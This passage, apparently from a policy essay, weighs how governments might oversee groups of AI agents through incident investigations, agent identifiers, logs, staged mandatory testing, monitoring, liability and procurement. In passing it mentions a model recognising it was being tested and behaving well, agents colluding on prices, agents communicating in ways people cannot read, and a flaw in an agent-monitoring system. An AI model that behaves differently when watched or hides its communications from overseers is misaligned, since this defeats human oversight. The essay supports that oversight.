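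She proposes a coordinated investigation. The Commission would publish criteria for starting one, set minimum expectations for what companies share, and clarify the AI Office's role when an incident crosses borders. Voluntary pilots would help determine what to publish afterwards. She also wants users, researchers and civil society groups to be able to report suspected incidents, because a pattern across several companies may be easier to see from outside.

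An investigator could join the three reports only if each company kept records in a compatible form. Every running agent would need a unique identifier, every message its own number, and every log entry a reliable timestamp. The investigator could then put the forecast, the new minimum and the purchase in order and see the loop they formed. Companies could keep their prices and instructions private from each other by sending their records only to the investigator.

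Outside investigators already do some of this work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR helped document the July attack and is now looking into the Anthropic incidents. An organisation that has examined both companies can look for common causes that neither company would find alone. But the companies invited METR in both cases. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the government should be able to send qualified outsiders into a developer after an incident.

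### Whether to require tests now

Supporters of an early mandate first argue that voluntary access is weak. Sexton says developers can walk away from voluntary review at any time. Even willing companies decide much of what evaluators see. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher OpenAI dismissed, watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that the company's chief executive had already promised, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group.

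Nugteren adds that networks of agents may become entrenched and harder to govern once people use them widely. If the hardware marketplace requires logs and identifiers before it opens, each company can include them when it builds its agent. If it adds the requirement a few years later, 600 companies may have to alter working systems, and many will object. Leicht fears that a government without steady oversight will eventually have to either let development continue unchecked or shut it down.

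One argument for running pilots first is that the science of AI testing is immature. AI researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. In 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that a network of government institutes agreed on the need to test whole systems but had no settled best practice. A compulsory test might therefore give a false sense of safety. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) shows a case in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised that it was being tested and decided against misbehaving. A regulator that saw only the good behaviour would have learned little about how the model behaves in real use.

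A mandate could also lock in a poor testing method. Fathom supports compulsory verification but opposes writing a single test into a statute. Mandatory testing could favour large companies too. The Institute for Security and Technology compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets when it reaches the frontier. The $7.8 million group test described earlier would cost the security start-up with 5,000 agents about a quarter of its annual spending, but it would cost a developer that spends $3.3 billion a year only about a quarter of one percent.

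Supporters can answer most of these objections by proposing a mandate that requires access and an honest report but doesn't prescribe a method or set a pass mark. Testers would choose their own methods and list what they hadn't tested, so nobody could present a short test as proof of safety. The regulator could pay for small companies' tests from the levy on large developers. Compulsory access may improve the science, because testers would learn most from the systems they can't currently examine. Leicht expects testers to become more willing to criticise developers once they no longer need an invitation to test.

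People who want pilots can reply that voluntary access is more reliable than it looks. Leicht himself thinks the largest developers would follow a clear request from the White House, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't risk their planned stock market listings, although he objects to governing this way. Supporters of pilots can also say that identifiers and logs would prevent much of the entrenchment without compulsory tests. This argument is good for marketplaces but weaker for internal groups of agents, where the danger comes from what the agents do inside one company and access depends entirely on that company.

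Nugteren wants regulators to require interaction tests, but also wants standards writers to develop the methods through pilots before finalizing them. Apollo Research thinks developers should begin testing intermediate models at once, and start inspecting training data with old runs or small slices of newer ones. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because both positions are compatible with compulsory access and flexible methods.

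### A staged approach

A law could use this common ground by introducing its requirements in three stages.

1. Disclosure. Large developers and operators of big groups with sensitive tools would have to state whether anyone had tested their agents together, keep compatible logs and report incidents. They could begin within months, because this needs no new test method.
2. Required tests. Independent testers would examine the largest developers' internal groups first, then the other groups above the threshold. Developers would publish the results and respond to them, but a poor result wouldn't automatically block a system.
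3. Conditions on release and use. Regulators could limit the number of agents, their tools or their contacts, and could refuse release if no condition made the danger acceptable.

The law should also set the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Before test results can restrict a product, testers might have to find at least 90% of the flaws a regulator had planted in reference systems, and two independent teams might have to reach similar conclusions about the same group of agents. Their predictions should also roughly match what monitoring later finds in real use. If the methods never meet these standards, the law would still require tests, which would produce useful warnings, but the results could not restrict products.

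A staged law could stall if companies that dislike the final stage keep finding faults in the testing methods. To prevent this, the law could set a date, perhaps two years after the first required tests, by which the regulator must either impose conditions or explain publicly why it isn't ready. Emergency powers would need to apply from the start, since a dangerous system might appear during the disclosure stage.

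This approach gives up some early protection to avoid restricting products because of poor tests. That is reasonable for price collusion or wasted work, where mistakes are usually reversible. For groups of agents that can attack computer systems, regulators should move through the stages faster and could require containment from the start, because the evidence for containment is already strong.

### Identifiers, monitoring, liability, insurance and procurement

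Verifiable identifiers for agents would let companies and investigators determine which agents took part in an interaction. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* recommends them, along with model registries. Identifiers are essential for linking incident reports and would make joint tests easier to run. But they can't replace tests, because an agent with a valid identifier can still join a cartel, and a criminal might not use one.

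Monitoring covers real partners and unexpected situations that no test included. If it is fast enough, it can also stop harm in progress, which is why the Cooperative AI Foundation wants automated containment. Nugteren warns that agents may exchange messages too quickly for people to review, and may increasingly communicate in forms that people can't read. Monitors also need testing, since the flaw that METR and Redwood found was in a system built to watch agents.

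Liability is the closest substitute for required tests. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test its agents, and it can choose a method that fits its system. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a workable liability rule must define the standard of care, who may sue, and whether following official requirements protects a company or merely counts as evidence of care. Liability is harder to apply to groups of agents, because several companies may each have contributed a little to the harm. The damage from a catastrophe might also exceed everything a company owns, which weakens the incentive to test where testing matters most.

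Insurance could spread that cost, and an insurer might charge less to cover a group of agents that an independent tester had examined. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and few involve groups of agents. They would need test results and incident reports to set a sensible price, so a testing requirement would probably help an insurance market develop.

Procurement rules can start sooner because a buyer can put them in its next contract. Nugteren proposes templates that let a buyer specify how agents should identify themselves, coordinate and keep logs. Apollo Research suggests that the US Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security write acceptable failure rates into their agreements for prototypes. The government could use such contracts to try a standard on a few suppliers and revise it before making it law, though the standard would bind only companies that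 want the contract.
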